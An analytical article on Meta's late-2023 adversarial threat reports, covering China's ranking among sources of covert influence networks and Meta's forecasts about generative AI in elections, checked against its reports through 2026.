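# Meta's late-2023 threat reports and their warnings about generative AI in the 2024 elections

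## What the two reports were and how China came to be ranked third

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, regularly publishes reports on the covert political campaigns it finds and removes from its platforms. Two of them came out around the turn of 2024, ahead of elections in the United States, Europe and many other places. The report for the third quarter of 2023 (the November report) came out on 30 November 2023. In it, Meta ranked China third, after Russia and Iran, among the sources of the foreign campaigns it had removed, and described what it expected of generative AI in the coming elections. The report for the fourth quarter (the February report) came out in mid-February 2024 and mainly covered spyware firms, three newly removed networks and Russian activity since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

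The ranking and the AI forecast both come from the November report, *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023), though people sometimes credit them to the February one. At the time, Ben Nimmo led Meta's threat intelligence work and Nathaniel Gleicher its security policy. Meta's own short summaries of the two reports are consistent with this attribution. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023* (2023) describes the November report as covering the challenges of generative AI and the three countries, including China, from which most foreign influence operations had come so far. The summary of the February report in *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2023* (2024) includes neither the ranking nor the forecast, and press coverage of that report concentrated on the spyware firms and the takedowns. The February report may still repeat some of the earlier material in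 passing, since summaries omit details.

The dates may explain the mix-up. Meta names each report after the quarter it covers and publishes it in the next one, so Meta (2024) lists the third-quarter report under November 2023, which falls in the fourth quarter. "Meta's report from the fourth quarter of 2023" could therefore mean either report. Nimmo also talked about China again in February, which may have added to the confusion. At the briefing for the fourth-quarter report, he called the emergence of Chinese influence operations "the greatest change in the threat landscape", according to Engadget's *Meta takes down Chinese Facebook accounts posing as US military families*.

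### What Meta looks for

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public debate by people who hide who they are. Meta enforces a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). By Nimmo and colleagues' definition, people engage in CIB when they work together to manipulate public debate in pursuit of some strategic aim and depend on fake accounts to do it. The definition covers a state broadcaster's employees using fake accounts to run a supposedly independent news page, but not the broadcaster posting propaganda under its own name. Meta applies it regardless of what the operators post or whether they are foreign or domestic.

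Meta removes a fake network for its fake accounts and coordination, whether people or AI made its content. Operators of such a network may use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. They may also use deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

An investigation can start inside the company or with a tip from police, researchers or journalists. Investigators then look for evidence linking accounts to one another. In the case of Spamouflage, a sprawling pro-China operation that Meta exposed in August 2023, Michigan Public (2023) reported that Meta found a new cluster of fake accounts in 2022, aimed at a human rights group, and connected it to sets of accounts it had removed over several years. The links were repetitive posts, quirky headlines, misspellings,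 apparently automated translations and similar posting times. The clusters were based in different parts of China but shared internet infrastructure. Meta's *Security* describes the company's approach of removing an entire network at once rather than account by account. Meta counts all the accounts in such a network as a single network.

Describing a network as "from China" identifies where it originated, not who ran it. When Facebook, as the company was then called, removed a China-based network that had touched on the 2020 US presidential race, it traced the accounts to individuals in Fujian province but did not connect them to the Chinese government, according to AFP's *Facebook says fake accounts from China aimed at US politics* (2020). In early 2023, Meta linked another China-based network to an IT company. Meta sometimes identifies an operator only years later, as with an Iranian network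 that it removed in October 2020 without naming an operator and tied to Iran's state broadcaster in the November 2023 report.

### The November takedowns

The November report covers three new networks. The largest consisted of 4,789 Facebook accounts run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and posted about US politics and US-China relations. They took names and profile pictures from elsewhere on the internet and used American proxy addresses to hide their location. They copied much of their text word for word from X posts by politicians of both parties, including Nancy Pelosi and Matt Gaetz. Some posts were copied so carelessly that they still carried "RT", the X shorthand for a repost. Nimmo and colleagues could not tell whether the copying was meant to sharpen partisan tension, attract the politicians' supporters, or make the accounts look real.

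A much smaller Chinese network had 13 accounts and seven Groups, which about 1,400 accounts had joined. It mainly targeted India and Tibet. Its operators posed as journalists, lawyers and human-rights activists, including a non-existent adviser to Human Rights Watch. Some personas claimed to support Tibetan independence while accusing the Dalai Lama of corruption and more serious misconduct. Others, focused on the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, praised India's army and athletes but accused its government of supporting ethnic violence in the state of Manipur.

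From Russia came six Facebook accounts, one Page and three Instagram accounts, which Meta linked to employees of RT, the Russian state-controlled broadcaster. Meta had demoted and labelled Russian state media after the invasion of Ukraine, and these people responded by setting up two seemingly grassroots media brands, People Say and Military Wave. The Page and the Instagram accounts each drew about 1,000 followers. Russian embassies promoted the brands' Telegram channels, and after the takedown the operators carried on elsewhere under a new name. (The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* follows these networks onto X, TikTok and Telegram.)

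Meta says it removed all three before they won engagement from real communities. The company is judging its own work, but the follower numbers make the claim easy to believe for the two small ones.

### The February report

Much of the February report covered firms that sell spyware, which is software that secretly collects data from a phone or computer. Meta acted against eight of them. CyberScoop's *Meta details actions against eight spyware firms* lists them as Cy4Gate, RCS Labs, IPS Intelligence, Negg Group, Variston IT, TrueL IT, Mollitiam Industries and Protect Electronic Systems. They operated from Italy, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The firms used fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile photos, to gather information about targets and trick them into clicking on malicious links. Some also tested their tools by sending them between their own fake accounts. According to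 an article carried by Vulners, the products could access a device's location, photos and messages and switch on its microphone.

The three influence networks in the report came from China, Myanmar and Ukraine, and Vulners put the combined removals at more than 2,000 accounts, Pages and Groups. The China-based network made up little of that total. According to Engadget, it had 33 Facebook accounts, four Instagram profiles, six Pages and six Groups, and reached about 3,000 Facebook accounts. Its operators posed as American military families and anti-war activists, criticised US policy on Taiwan, Israel and Ukraine, and circulated a petition supposedly written by Americans. Meta did not attribute the network to a particular organisation. Dark Reading's *Meta Disrupts 8 Spyware Firms, 3 Fake News Networks* reports that Meta traced the Myanmar network to individuals in the country's military.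 That network praised the army to a domestic audience and disparaged ethnic minorities. The network from Ukraine promoted a Ukrainian politician, Viktor Razvadovskyi, and supported the government of Kazakhstan.

Meta reported that posting by Russian state-controlled media had fallen 55% from pre-war levels and engagement with it had fallen 94%. The figures came from Graphika, a firm that studies online networks and works with Meta. Graphika's *Faltering on Facebook, Ignored on Instagram* cites an earlier measurement, taken six months into the war, when posting was down 43% and engagement was down 80%. Meta credited its own enforcement for the decline in a statement quoted in IANS's *Russia-based spam accounts not gaining traction on our platforms*.

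Dark Reading went further and treated the decline as the reason none of the three new networks was Russian. That does not follow, because the percentages describe outlets that Russia openly controls, not covert networks. Meta saw many of those, and described short-lived, thinly disguised fake accounts spamming the internet in the hope that something would stick.

The February report also had an election warning, but it concerned politicians, journalists and influencers rather than AI. Meta observed that covert networks mostly reach real audiences by winning over such people, and it asked them to check unfamiliar material before sharing it.

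### What third place measures

The ranking is based on how many networks originating in each country Meta has removed since 2017. Nimmo and colleagues reported five China-based networks aimed at foreign audiences in 2023, more than from any other country that year, compared with two between 2017 and November 2020. They called this increase the most notable change since the 2020 election cycle. The comparison skips 2021 and 2022, but Meta's other reports provide enough information to fill that gap and track the total over time.

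In May 2023, Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) counted six Chinese networks in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023*, three of them reported in the previous seven months. Two of those three are in Meta (2023), the full report for that quarter. The third was reported in September 2022 by Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, which described it as the first Chinese operation aimed at US domestic politics before the 2022 midterms. Of the other three networks, two date from before December 2020, so the last must fall between then and September 2022.

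| When Meta reported them | New China-based networks | Total since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to November 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | 2 | 4 |
| May 2023 | 2 | 6 |
| August 2023 (Spamouflage) | 1 | 7 |
| November 2023 | 2 | 9 |
| February 2024 | 1 | 10 |
| May 2024 | 1 | 11 |
| August and December 2024 | 0 | 11 |

The August 2023 entry is the single Chinese operation in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2023* (2023). The running total then matches the ten operations Nimmo reported to journalists in February 2024, and Meta's *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) adds an eleventh. Neither Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) nor Torrey (2024), in *Q3 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*, lists a new Chinese operation. So the total was still 11 in December 2024, when Meta counted 39 operations from Russia and 31 from Iran.

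China was therefore a distant third, but it was catching up. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) lists 34 networks from Russia and 29 from Iran at the end of 2022. Over the next two years, Russia gained five, Iran two and China seven. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) and *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in February and May 2025, each list one more from China, which would bring its total to 13. An anonymous tally, the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, also places China third, with 15 networks by the end of 2025. But it lists fewer networks for Russia and Iran than Meta had counted a year earlier, so its numbers do not continue Meta's series.

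These totals count operations, regardless of size. The 4,789 accounts posing as Americans added one to China's total, and so did the 13 accounts aimed at India and Tibet, because Meta considered each group a separate operation. Spamouflage, with more than 8,600 accounts, Pages and Groups, also counts once, as does a Russian network of three accounts, the smallest Meta had found by the end of 2022.

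The count depends on how Meta separates one network from another. In mid-2023, some of the 4,789 accounts changed their names and pictures, began posing as people in India, and started liking and commenting on posts by the smaller Chinese network. Meta noted the overlap but counted the two networks separately. Had it counted them as one, China's total in November 2023 would have been eight instead of nine.

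Meta's count of networks leaves out some removals. If the people behind an old network return with new accounts, Meta removes those accounts as continued enforcement against the original network. That autumn it removed Iranian accounts and Pages aimed at Afghanistan on this basis. It also used a different policy to remove a handful of Iranian Instagram accounts posing as a conservative American news outlet. Neither group is among the three new networks in the November report. A country whose operators keep rebuilding the same operation can therefore look less active than one where new groups keep starting up.

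China's rank also depends on counting only foreign operations. Mexico had 13 networks by the end of 2022, more than China had a year later, and ranks below China only because Mexican operators mostly targeted other Mexicans. Gleicher said their audiences were sometimes no bigger than a particular town, according to The Record's *After more than 200 takedowns Meta confirms covert online campaigns have gone* (2022). About two-thirds of all the networks Meta had removed by then wholly or partly targeted domestic audiences.

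Meta can only count the operations it finds. Before the 2020 US election, it removed networks from Russia, Mexico and Iran after a tip from American law enforcement, but Nimmo and colleagues noted in November 2023 that the US government had not shared such information about foreign election interference since July. A rise in a country's total may mean more operations or better detection of them. The total also doesn't measure how many people the operations persuaded. By Meta's assessment, most of the five Chinese networks of 2023 never built a real audience.

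## What Meta predicted about generative AI and why

By November 2023, covert operators had been using AI-made material for about four years, and Nimmo and colleagues based their forecast on that record. They judged the known uses "limited and not very effective". Most of their evidence was profile photos, with a few examples of video and audio.

### The evidence up to November 2023

The first known case dates from December 2019, when Facebook removed a network promoting The BL, a US-based media company. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, Gleicher (2019) linked the network to Epoch Media Group, a US media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working for Epoch. Some of the fake accounts had AI-generated faces and posed as Americans to join Groups and post The BL's content there. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found dozens of accounts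 with such faces and knew of no earlier use on that scale.

More than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed between January and November 2022 included accounts that probably used AI-generated faces, according to Nimmo and Agranovich. Because this is a share of networks, one with a handful of these faces counts the same as one full of them.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), the technology behind these faces. A GAN trains two models against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real examples rather than the generator. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator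 can no longer tell them apart and gives every image a probability of one half. A generator trained on photographs of faces can then make a new face from each new set of random numbers.

For operators, downloading an AI-generated face is easier than stealing a photo or an account. In OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022), Nimmo also pointed out that nobody will complain, because the person doesn't exist. Investigators can't trace the picture with a reverse image search, as they can with a stolen photo.

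Generative adversarial networks (GANs) put the eyes in the same place in every picture, which makes the faces recognisable side by side. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) used this quirk to search the profiles of 254,275 active Twitter users. They estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% had GAN faces, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. They treat this as a minimum because their method may miss faces from more advanced models.

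Meta's best-known video example, a March 2022 deepfake that appeared to show Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms, did not come from any network Meta had identified on its platforms. The TV channel Ukraine 24 said hackers had put the same message on its news ticker and on the website Today, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The fake was crude, with Zelensky's head on a motionless body, and he could answer it quickly. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, warned in Fortune (2022) against assuming that later fakes would be as crude.

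The other video and audio examples came from Spamouflage, the pro-China operation. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes two videos from a made-up outlet, Wolf News, which the operation was promoting in late 2022. Graphika's researchers first thought the newsreaders were paid actors, then found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos. The newsreaders were avatars from Synthesia, a British company that sells AI video tools. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and no video had more than 300 views.

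The audio example comes from ASPI's *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians* (2023). ASPI, an Australian think tank, found around 2,000 fake accounts attacking at least 50 Canadian politicians and judged the accounts very likely to be part of Spamouflage. One doctored video used the face and voice of Liu Xin, a vlogger in Canada, to spread accusations against Justin Trudeau, and drew just over 100 views.

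Nimmo and colleagues concluded that Meta and others had exposed such efforts before the operators could build audiences. The BL was an exception, because about 55 million accounts, the vast majority outside the United States, followed its Pages when Facebook removed them. The fake faces may have contributed little to that following, since the network had also spent up to $9.5 million on advertising.

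### The warnings

Meta expected AI to increase the volume of misleading content. Spammers and scammers could produce more clickbait, and foreign operators could write convincingly for people whose language or culture they did not know. With so many elections in 2024, platforms needed to prepare for more synthetic material. Graphika had reached a similar view from the Wolf News videos. Synthesia's tools took minutes to use and cost from $30 a month, so Graphika saw fast, cheap production as their main benefit. Meta did not say how large the increase would be. Researchers could test the prediction by measuring the share of AI-made posts in comparable samples over time, but Meta supplied no starting figure.

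Meta also worried that during a crisis or an election, operators could quickly back up a false claim with AI-made images, audio or video and hope that mainstream media would pick it up. Meta relied partly on fact-checkers to stop this, and cited their work on deceptive audio in Slovakia's 2023 election campaign and on an AI-generated video of President Biden. For the 2026 US midterms, Meta (2026) describes a different check, Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note appears only when contributors who usually disagree agree on it, so a fake may spread widely first. Meta's warning can be tested case by case by checking whether a fabrication reached mainstream media before anyone corrected it, but Meta did not predict how often that would happen.

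AI could also help people forge supposedly hacked documents or recordings. Nimmo and colleagues knew of no covert operation that had done this, but they asked others to watch for it. They did not predict that it would happen, so a year without a case would not prove them wrong, though one well-documented case would show that the concern was justified.

Meta was more definite about evasion, saying that threat actors *will* try to get around new labelling standards and detection tools. This is testable, but a single attempt would confirm it. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) describes a probable example. The researchers examined 440 Twitter profile images that their classifier flagged as fake but a test based on eye position missed. They rated 303 as definitely or very likely AI-generated, and thought it probable that malicious accounts avoided the standard eye position on purpose.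 Meta did not forecast how often evasion would succeed, which matters more than whether it is attempted.

Meta's last warning was about domestic politics. Almost everyone objects to a foreign network using AI to deceive voters, but people disagree about how a real party or campaign may use it. Meta mentioned a Polish party that had reportedly used AI-generated audio against its opponents, and AI-assisted ads early in the 2024 US race. Meta was describing an existing disagreement more than predicting one.

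Meta did set a rule for advertisers. Klepper (2023), in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*, reported it on 8 November, two months after Google adopted a policy of its own. From the start of 2024, anyone running an ad about politics, elections or social issues would have to disclose photorealistic images or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that they had digitally created or altered to:

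- depict a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- depict a realistic-looking person who does not exist or an event that did not happen, or alter footage of a real event; or
- depict an event that allegedly happened, without being a true recording of it.

Clegg (2023) explained in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* that Meta's advertising rule covered other digital techniques as well as AI. But the rule depended on advertisers' honesty and applied only to ads, so it did little about ordinary posts from fake accounts. In February 2024 Clegg added that Meta would start labelling AI images in ordinary posts when it could detect industry-standard markers in them. The advertising rule was still in force in June 2026, by which time Meta also required people to disclose realistic AI video and audio in ordinary posts.

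Meta also expected AI to help moderators. In its first tests, language models trained on its content rules seemed able to outperform or improve its existing systems for finding violations. Meta was already using the models to remove harmless posts from reviewers' queues. Nimmo and colleagues gave no error rates, so outsiders could not check the claim.

### Why Meta did not expect AI to change much

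Despite the warnings, Meta thought AI-generated content was unlikely to help covert networks escape detection. Before operators post anything, they have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts, which leaves traces that do not depend on what the accounts post. Networks had already used AI-generated faces as profile photos for years. The faces had not protected them and had sometimes tipped researchers off.

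This assumes that AI changes what accounts post but not how investigators connect them. But investigators also use clues in the posts, such as the repetition and misspellings that helped Meta connect the clusters of Spamouflage. A language model could remove these clues by writing different, fluent text for each account, though it would not hide shared internet infrastructure. GAN faces are also a limited precedent, because they exposed operators through a quirk that images from other generators may not share.

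It would count against Meta's view if a network used AI to vary its posts and went undetected for a long time, especially if investigators concluded that the AI had delayed detection. Discoveries by outsiders are a better test of this than Meta's own reports, though they also leave out networks that nobody has found.

Meta also doubted that AI would solve the operators' main problem. Nimmo and colleagues argued that sophisticated actors could already produce content but struggled to get real people to engage with it. The largest of the November takedowns supports this well. The operators got fluent, topical American text simply by copying politicians' posts, but they still failed to win an audience.

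Meta treated making content and winning an audience as separate problems. The two overlap if clumsy posts lead people to ignore an operation, and Meta's warning about operators who lack language skills implies that this sometimes happens. Meta avoided contradicting itself by limiting its reassurance to "sophisticated" actors, but it did not say which actors it considered sophisticated. The strongest evidence against Meta's argument would be a network whose real audience grew after it adopted AI, while similar networks without AI stayed small. A large following alone would not be enough, because operators can also build one through advertising, as The BL may have done.

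Meta also assumed that operators want an audience, but ASPI thought the Canadian campaign probably aimed to harass and intimidate its targets. RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* describes a later campaign, in 2024 and 2025, that used explicit AI-generated images and tried to make the targets' social media accounts unusable. A campaign like that can do harm even if nobody else engages with it, so low engagement is poor evidence that it failed.

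Meta's two reassurances about generative AI can be tested only in part, because Meta called change "unlikely" without giving a probability or a date and added that its assessment would evolve.

### Predictions that were not about AI

Meta expected foreign operators to keep borrowing real partisan arguments instead of creating original content. "We should expect foreign influence operations to try and leverage authentic parties and debates", Nimmo told journalists, according to The Record's *Russian and Chinese interference networks are ‘building audiences’ ahead of 2024*. Researchers can test this prediction by checking whether a network's posts are copies. The prediction also weakens the warning about volume, because an operator who can copy posts has less need to generate them.

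Meta thought that if relations with China became an issue in an election, China-based operations would probably try to influence that debate. One network had already moved from US politics to Czechia while Czechs were debating whether to leave the "16+1", a diplomatic format with China. The prediction is reasonably precise. A fair test would identify the elections where China was a major issue before looking for networks.

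Meta predicted that Russian attempts at interference would increase the more that debates in Europe and North America focused on support for Ukraine. Russian operations had concentrated on the war since February 2022. One of them, Doppelganger, had recently added websites about US and European domestic politics, with names such as ElectionWatch and 50 States of Lie. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing countries, or periods within one country, but they would need a measure of how prominent Ukraine was in each debate.

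Meta also expected networks to spread faster across smaller platforms and their own websites as the large platforms stepped up enforcement. Spamouflage was already on more than 50 platforms. This is the most measurable prediction because anyone can count the services a network uses. However, Meta gave no average for earlier networks as a baseline.

Meta predicted that hack-and-leak operations, which publish stolen, altered or invented documents as leaks to influence debate, would "remain a potent tool". In one past case, the Russian operation Secondary Infektion spread documents stolen from a British minister shortly before the 2019 general election. It is easy to test whether such leaks happen, but harder to test whether they are potent, because Meta set no standard for potency.

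Finally, Meta expected more perception hacking, in which operators gain influence by making people believe that manipulation is everywhere. In earlier US elections, Russian and Iranian operators had claimed to be running campaigns large enough to sway the result, but the evidence showed that their campaigns were small and ineffective. This prediction is testable but easy to confirm, since it would take only one such claim that outside evidence contradicts.

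### How the press reported the forecast

CNBC's story, which NBC Boston carried, began with a warning that advances in generative AI could "supercharge" China's covert campaigns, but Nimmo and colleagues had not tied their AI warnings to China in particular. A summary point above the story wrongly added that Meta had seen no evidence of covert operations using the technology. Meta had described such operations going back to 2019 and judged their use of AI ineffective. The error probably came from a narrower statement quoted in the body of the story, that Meta had seen no AI use for hack-and-leak claims.

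AFP's *Meta says China-based influence efforts ramp up* (2023) overstated Gleicher's point. It paraphrased him as saying that operators were already using AI to "crank out" convincing fakes, but in the quotation that follows, he said only that they *can* use it to make more convincing content. Axios' *Meta says it disrupted China-based influence operations to divide Americans* repeated the warning about volume and called China the most prolific source of influence operations, which was true of 2023 but not of the full count since 2017. CyberScoop defined perception hacking as making claims that look true but aren't, which would cover almost any disinformation.

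The Record stayed closer to Meta's text but said little about AI. Like CNBC, AFP and Axios, it did not report Meta's argument that AI was unlikely to defeat detection or win operators an audience.

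## What Meta's own records showed during and after 2024

Meta kept publishing threat reports during and after the 2024 elections, so readers can check its forecast against them. But the reports cover only the networks Meta caught, and in them Meta is assessing its own defences.

### How the networks of 2024 used AI

In its reports on the four quarters of 2024, Meta described 20 new networks. Thirteen used AI-made material, although six of those used it only for profile photos, as operators had since 2019. The other seven also used it for text, other images or video:

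| Reported | Network and main target | Made with AI, or probably so | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | China-based, Sikhs worldwide | Posters | 2,700 | Under 100 |
| May 2024 | Israel-based, US and Canada | Comments | 500 | 2,000 |
| August 2024 | Russia-based, English and French speakers | Articles, newsreader videos | 300 | 1,800 |
| August 2024 | Vietnam-based, several countries | Memes | 38,000 | 0 |
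| December 2024 | Lebanon-based, Israel | Newsreader videos | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| February 2025 | Benin-based, France | Images | 18,000 | No accounts |
| February 2025 | Ghana-based, Ghana | Comments | 38,000 | 880,000 |

The operators of the China-based network posed as Sikhs and invented an activist movement, Operation K, which called for protests in Australia and New Zealand. According to Meta's May 2024 report, they probably used AI to make the movement's posters. Most of the engagement came from the network's own fake accounts.

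Meta linked the Israel-based network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The network's 510 Facebook accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. They commented on the Pages of news organisations and US lawmakers, adding links to the operation's websites. Meta thought AI had probably written some of the comments. Many comments were unrelated to the posts, and real users often replied by calling them propaganda.

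The Russia-based network used AI more widely. Its operators ran fictitious news websites, such as Euro Top News, and filled them with articles that resembled stories from Fox News, Deutsche Welle and other outlets. Meta's August 2024 report describes the articles as probable AI summaries, meant to make copied material look original. The operators also posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube, but on Facebook and Instagram they mostly posted links to their websites.

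The larger follower counts in the table are poor evidence that AI attracted people. The Ghana-based network supported a candidate in Ghana's presidential election, but the vast majority of its Instagram followers were outside the country. In its February 2025 report, Meta took this as a sign of fake engagement. The AI-written comments drew little or no response from real users. The Vietnam-based network, which mainly criticised Qatar, had spent about $1.2 million on ads.

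Meta's assessment of AI hardly changed during the year. In May it had seen no new AI tactic that would stop it from disrupting networks, and no broad trend towards photorealistic fakes of politicians. In August it concluded that AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains", and it repeated this in its December 2024 report. Meta did not explain how it judged productivity. It could see what the operators posted on its apps, but usually not how long the work took or what it cost.

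### The election review of December 2024

In Meta's review of the year's elections, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) wrote that the feared effects of generative AI did not seem to have materialised in a significant way on Meta's services. His main evidence was that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major election periods. He listed these as the elections in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, along with the European Parliament election.

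That figure depends on what fact-checkers looked at. Suppose they rated 200,000 posts as misinformation, and 1,600 of those were AI-made posts about politics. The share would be only 0.8%, despite the 1,600 fakes. It would still be 0.8% if another 5,000 fakes circulated that no fact-checker examined, and it would be the same however many people saw each fake.

Clegg's wording also suggests that he counted only AI content about elections, politics or social topics, but compared it with fact-checked misinformation on every subject. If only 50,000 of the 200,000 posts in the example were about those topics, AI would account for 3.2% of them, four times the headline share.

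The figure is still good evidence against the worst fears of early 2024. If AI fakes had flooded Meta's platforms, the share would probably have been well above 1%, unless fact-checkers had missed most of them. But the figure doesn't show how many people AI misled, and it leaves out other platforms. Clegg noted that operators had posted fictitious videos about the US elections on X and Telegram, and that American intelligence agencies had linked the videos to Russia. Only a few people in the US reposted them on Meta's apps.

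Meta can't repeat the measurement in the same way for American elections, because it announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes. Meta could count how many posts with notes are AI-made, but that figure would miss fakes that contributors still disagree about, and a difference from 2024 could be due to the change of method.

Clegg also reported that Meta had removed around 20 new covert operations during 2024. He said that in the month before the US election, its image generator, Imagine, had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Walz and Biden. That is nearly 20,000 requests a day, which shows considerable demand, but many may have been jokes. Clegg did not report how many similar requests got through, and anyone Meta refused could try another company's generator.

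Clegg said at a press briefing that he doubted AI had been "a particularly effective tool for them to evade our trip wires", according to AFP's *Meta says no sign of AI bedevilling elections in 2024* (2024).

### Doppelganger, China and the hack of the Trump campaign

Meta had expected Russian interference to increase where political debate focused on Ukraine. The best evidence Meta offered for this comes from Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real news outlets. In December 2024, Meta reported that Doppelganger had entered domestic politics in several countries, including the United States before the election, but always to weaken support for Ukraine. This fits the prediction, but Meta did not compare countries or periods, so it did not show that more debate about Ukraine led to more interference.

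Ukraine remained a theme of Doppelganger's later campaigns, but its operators also had other interests. In mid-November 2024, they stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's apps and concentrated on Germany, France and Israel. They began to portray the United States as an unreliable partner. In early 2026 the operation went quiet for more than a month, then returned in March to attack the Tisza party before Hungary's election. According to Meta's August 2026 report, organisations behind Doppelganger also ran separate campaigns, one of which promoted a pro-Russian billionaire and his party before Armenia's election in June.

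Doppelganger's operators also used AI to evade detection, as Meta had predicted. They generated new images for their ads so that automated systems would not match them to pictures Meta had already blocked. Some of these images showed hands with six or more fingers, and one showed a burning burger with a disembodied hand behind it. The operators also broke up words with stray punctuation, sometimes making them unreadable. Shortly before the US election, they repeatedly submitted ads containing croissants, apparently to test Meta's filters. Meta says it blocked these ads before anyone saw them.

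Doppelganger's operators still used undamaged images and readable text on other services. They also posted material on Reddit, Pinterest, Tumblr and Medium and tried to link to it from Meta's apps. This supports Meta's prediction that networks would spread across more services as enforcement increased. It also means that Doppelganger's failure on Facebook is weak evidence that it failed elsewhere.

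Meta's expectation of more perception hacking also has some support. By August 2024, Meta thought Doppelganger had gained far more from its notoriety than from its attempts to deceive people. Meta suggested that the operators might use this reputation to justify their budgets or undermine trust, but it did not establish that this was their plan.

There is less evidence for the prediction that China-based operators would join election debates about relations with China. The new Chinese networks that Meta reported between May 2024 and May 2025 targeted Sikhs, Tibetans living abroad, and people in Taiwan, Japan and Myanmar. None focused on the US election, although trade with China was a campaign issue. In its May 2025 report, Meta described accounts that accused Taiwanese politicians of corruption and criticised Japan's military ties with the United States, but did not connect either effort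 to an election. This list excludes any renewed activity by older operations such as Spamouflage. By August 2026, Meta had counted 14 networks from China, still the third most of any country.

Hack-and-leak operations continued, as Meta had expected, and the most prominent target was Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* sets out charges against three employees of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Prosecutors allege that in May 2024 the hackers began breaking into personal accounts of people connected to the campaign and stole emails and internal documents. In late June and early July, they allegedly sent some of the material to three people they thought were working for Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied. From late July until the end of August, they allegedly offered journalists documents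 about possible vice-presidential candidates.

Meta's part in the case was small. It blocked a few WhatsApp accounts whose operators posed as technical support staff for AOL, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Meta's *Taking Action Against Malicious Accounts in Iran* (2024) links the accounts to APT42, an Iranian hacking group, and lists people associated with the Biden and Trump administrations among the targets. Some of the targets had reported the messages, and Meta found no evidence that their accounts had been compromised. CyberScoop reported that US officials accused the same group of hacking the Trump campaign's email. Meta announced its action in August, after the alleged hack, and did not claim to have stopped it.

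The charges describe stolen documents rather than AI forgeries, so they support Meta's general prediction about leaks but not its specific concern about AI. They are also weak evidence that leaks were "potent", because they describe attempts to interest campaign staff and reporters but don't show any effect on voters.

Meta reported two smaller cases. An Iranian network directed people to websites that supposedly held hacked Israeli government documents, but Meta could not tell whether the documents were genuine. A network from Belarus spread material from a hack of a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Meta's December 2025 report.

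### Wider use of AI in 2025 and 2026

Operators began to use AI for more of their work. In December 2025, Meta described a domestic network in India that used AI to generate profile photos, biographies, images, captions and comments. About 102,100 accounts followed its Pages and 74,400 followed its Instagram accounts. Meta concluded that AI made it easier to start and expand operations, but that its own defences remained robust.

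Meta's March 2026 report covers a network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's media wing. Its operators posed as people from Balochistan, a Pakistani province, and promoted the central government. They used AI to identify possible targets, write in English and Urdu, and make realistic videos of journalists who did not exist. Meta said such videos might otherwise have taken significant resources. This suggests that AI gave at least this operation a larger benefit than the "incremental" gains of 2024.

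By August 2026, Meta was calling AI-made content "a near-standard component" of influence operations. It said every network in that month's report had used generative AI in some form. That covers everything from a single profile photo to automated production, and readers can't fully check the claim because some of Meta's descriptions, such as those of a network based in France and Spain and one from Russia, mention no AI use.

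The clearest change was in automated comments. An Israel-based operation, probably working for several clients, connected its fake accounts to an AI company's model, which produced comments in bulk. The comments suited the posts they answered, unlike many of those from STOIC's network two years earlier. The operators used the comments to make their main accounts look popular so that they would reach more real people. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts from this network. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the operators created brands that attacked candidates.

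AI video had also become common among both state-linked groups and firms for hire. The operators of the Armenian election campaign made videos of invented people who matched the profile photos on their accounts. Another Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its analysts were AI-generated and spoke to the camera, and its research papers were credited to authors who did not exist.

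Meta still maintained that behavioral detection worked, and said it had exposed these networks through behavioral and technical signals. The Israel-based operation fits that view, because someone had to set up and coordinate more than a thousand accounts to post the AI-generated comments.

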